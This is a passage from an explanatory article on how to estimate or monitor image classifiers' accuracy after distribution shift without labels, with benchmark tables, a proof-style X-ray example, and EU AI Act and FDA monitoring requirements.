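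A third approach compares networks trained separately on the same task and uses the share of images on which they disagree to estimate their error rate. It fails when the networks make the same mistakes. If two networks each mislabel 15% of images, and both give the same wrong answer on 12%, they disagree on 6%. Their estimated accuracy would be 94%, although their true accuracy is 85%.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared these methods with their own, which also uses CLIP. It blends CLIP's predictions with those of the tested network, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, and measures how well the network agrees with the blend. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true error rates, in percentage points. The natural variants, which include CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, consist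 of new photographs rather than artificially altered ones.

| Method | All 18 groups of tests | Natural variants of CIFAR-10 | Natural variants of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.30 | 11.54 | 5.81 |
| Disagreement | 14.87 | 7.04 | 6.27 |
| Confidence threshold | 8.45 | 12.00 | 2.45 |
| Blend with CLIP | 6.53 | 2.14 | 2.16 |

The confidence threshold worked well on the ImageNet variants but would be of little use on the CIFAR-10 ones, because an estimate that is typically wrong by 12 points cannot reliably reveal an 8-point drop in accuracy. The tests included networks saved partway through training, so the errors for fully trained networks may differ.

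The blend with CLIP did best on average, but it depends on CLIP being good at the task. On handwritten digits, the blend's estimate was off by 12.42 points, while the estimate from average confidence was off by only 1.97. A hospital would need labeled scans to check that CLIP classifies them well before trusting the blend's estimate.

### Do the estimates pick the better model?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten label-free methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they used rank correlation to check whether models with higher estimated accuracy were actually more accurate. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

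The table shows three of the methods. The second compares average confidence on the new images with average confidence on the old ones. The third predicts accuracy from how often models agree on both sets.

| Test images | Confidence threshold | Change in average confidence | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial changes | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ImageNetV2, all three versions | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
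| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 |
| CheXpert, X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 |

The methods did best on artificial changes and ImageNetV2, and worst on the two medical datasets. Good results on ImageNetV2 are less useful than they look, because a model's original accuracy already predicts its rank there almost perfectly.

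A check that correlates negatively with accuracy is worse than no information, because it tends to rank weaker models higher. The CheXpert test images all showed ill women, so accuracy on them is the same as sensitivity. Networks whose confidence fell least on these X-rays tended to detect the fewest cases. Yu and colleagues suggest that networks can be overconfident about groups for which a cue points to the wrong answer. In their example, networks that had learned to associate blond hair with women confidently labelled blond men as not blond.

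Even a perfect rank correlation would not mean the estimates were accurate. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 10 points would still put the models in the right order. That order would help a hospital choose between classifiers but not decide whether the best one was accurate enough.

### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can use unlabelled images to estimate the accuracy of every classifier under every kind of shift, because the same images can be consistent with different accuracies.

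Suppose X-rays either show a shadow or do not, and a classifier reports illness whenever there is a shadow. At the old hospital, half the patients are ill. The classifier detects 90% of them and correctly clears 70% of the healthy patients, so its accuracy is 80%. It reports illness in 60% of patients, and 75% of those reports are correct. When it reports no illness, it is correct 87.5% of the time.

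At a new hospital, only 36% of X-rays show a shadow. There are at least two possible reasons:

- Illness is rarer, but ill and healthy patients produce shadows as often as before. Then 10% of patients are ill, and accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.
- Shadows are rarer, but a shadow means illness as often as before. Then accuracy is 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%.

The unlabelled X-rays are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them and the old data can show whether accuracy fell by 8 points or rose by 3. Finding out requires either knowing which kind of change occurred or labelling some images. More unlabelled X-rays would only make the estimate of 36% more precise. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar limit for methods that give a set of possible labels instead of one.

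Most estimation methods assume that the relation between image and label stays the same, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). In hospitals, the frequency of disease and the quality of the images may change together. A change in the mix of classes alone can also distort these estimates. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), which studied radar signals rather than photographs, found that average confidence was more sensitive to changes in the mix of predicted classes than a method that used the mix of training labels as its reference.

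### Detecting that the images have changed

Shift detection checks whether new images differ from the old ones, but it doesn't estimate how much accuracy a classifier loses as a result. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested it on aerial photographs. A classifier on a drone may be used over a new landscape or in a new season.

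Three networks trained to recognise scenes in one collection were tested on two others, using only the classes the collections shared. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 88.2% on one collection and from 98.2% to 84.4% on the other. The best network, a vision transformer, lost about 5 and 7 percentage points.

To detect these shifts, the researchers used the numbers that each network calculates just before it chooses a class. One group of methods compared batches of 16, 32 or 64 new images with a reference set. Detection generally improved with larger batches. Some methods flagged most shifted batches of 16, while others needed many more images. The reported detection rates cover only shifted batches, but a useful method must also rarely flag familiar ones.

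The researchers also tested methods that check each image separately. With the ResNet-18 on the second collection, these methods had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. At a cut-off that correctly identified 95% of the images from one source, they misidentified 83% to 88% of the images from the other. Most took less than a millisecond per image, which matters on a drone, but they would make too many errors to be used alone to determine which images to trust.

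Batches work better because averaging reduces the random variation between images. If the scores of old and new images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 means that the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. The average score of 16 images varies a quarter as much as a single score, so the same difference is nearly four standard deviations of the batch average. However, the site has to wait for a full batch, and the classifier may already have made mistakes by then.

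Accuracy doesn't always fall when a shift is detected. A new scanner might make every picture slightly brighter without changing any of the classifier's answers, and a shift test with enough pictures would detect even a tiny change in brightness. Accuracy can also fall without an obvious shift. Every model was less accurate on CIFAR-10.1 than on the original test set, although a network trained to tell the two sets of pictures apart did little better than guessing. A site can respond to a shift alarm by labeling a fresh sample sooner, but it shouldn't treat the lack of an alarm as evidence that the classifier still works.

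### Letting the classifier abstain

In selective prediction, a classifier labels an image only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. A perfect version would pass on the images it would mislabel before any others. A classifier that is right about 90% of images could then label that 90% without error. If it had to label 95%, its accuracy on those could be at most 90/95, or 94.7%.

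Real classifiers fall short of this limit, and Rabanser and Papernot identify five reasons: some images are ambiguous, the model may be too simple, it may rank its answers badly by confidence, the evaluation data are limited, and training may be imperfect or the images may have shifted. Ordinary calibration helps little because it changes the confidence values but rarely their order. If a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one, calibration may lower both values, but the classifier will still reject the right answer first. Better methods have to change the order, for example by combining the predictions of several models.

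After a shift, a threshold chosen on old images can reject more images and still let through more mistakes. Suppose a classifier accepts 800 of 1,000 images at the old site and gets 16 of them wrong, an accuracy of 98%. At a new site, it might accept only 600 of 1,000 and get 48 wrong, an accuracy of 92%. Without labels, staff would notice the 200 extra rejections but not that the error rate among accepted images had quadrupled. The problem is worse when the classifier is confidently wrong, as with the blond men, because the threshold then accepts the mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that shift requires its own remedies, such as training designed to withstand it.

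A site can check the accepted answers against labels. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labelled examples it takes to certify that at least 90% of a system's accepted answers are correct, with at most a 5% risk of a false certificate. This is practical only if the true error rate is somewhat below 10%. The table gives the number of examples needed for an 80% chance of passing.

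| Number of groups certified | True error rate | Labelled examples per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

With 179 examples, the classifier passes if it gets at most 11 wrong. Testing fifty groups separately, such as different kinds of patient, requires more examples per group because each extra test is another chance to pass a classifier that should fail. An error rate close to the limit increases the number of examples needed much more, since it takes many to distinguish 9% from 10%. Combining groups reduces the number of labels needed but can hide a group for which the classifier works badly.

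The certificate, like an ordinary confidence interval, applies only to images from the same distribution as the labelled sample. Even a local certificate can therefore become invalid when the scanner or the patients change.

### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, a category that covers many uses affecting health, safety or fundamental rights, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The law sets no single minimum. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, according to the Commission's *Recital 74* page. For a hospital, a declared accuracy from external validation would be much better evidence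 than the same figure from a random split of the developer's images.

The Act's data rules require checks for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, and measures to prevent and correct them. Checking for bias may require information that data-protection law restricts, such as a patient's ethnicity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, extends providers' limited permission to use such information to the organisations that deploy high-risk systems. This could help a hospital find accuracy losses in some patient groups that don't show in an overall average.

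The same regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons to change the Act. According to the EU AI Act's *Article 15* text, the accuracy rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The Commission may limit some requirements for these products where an existing safety law gives equivalent protection.

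The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, observes in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA lists changes in patients, clinical practice and equipment among the possible causes of declining performance, and says continued monitoring is increasingly relevant to safe use.

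The FDA asked manufacturers, hospitals and others how they monitor devices in use, what prompts a closer evaluation, and how they respond when performance falls. It also asked for examples of methods already working at scale in clinics. The comment period ended on 1 December 2025. The request created no new duties, and the FDA stated that the request was neither draft nor final guidance.
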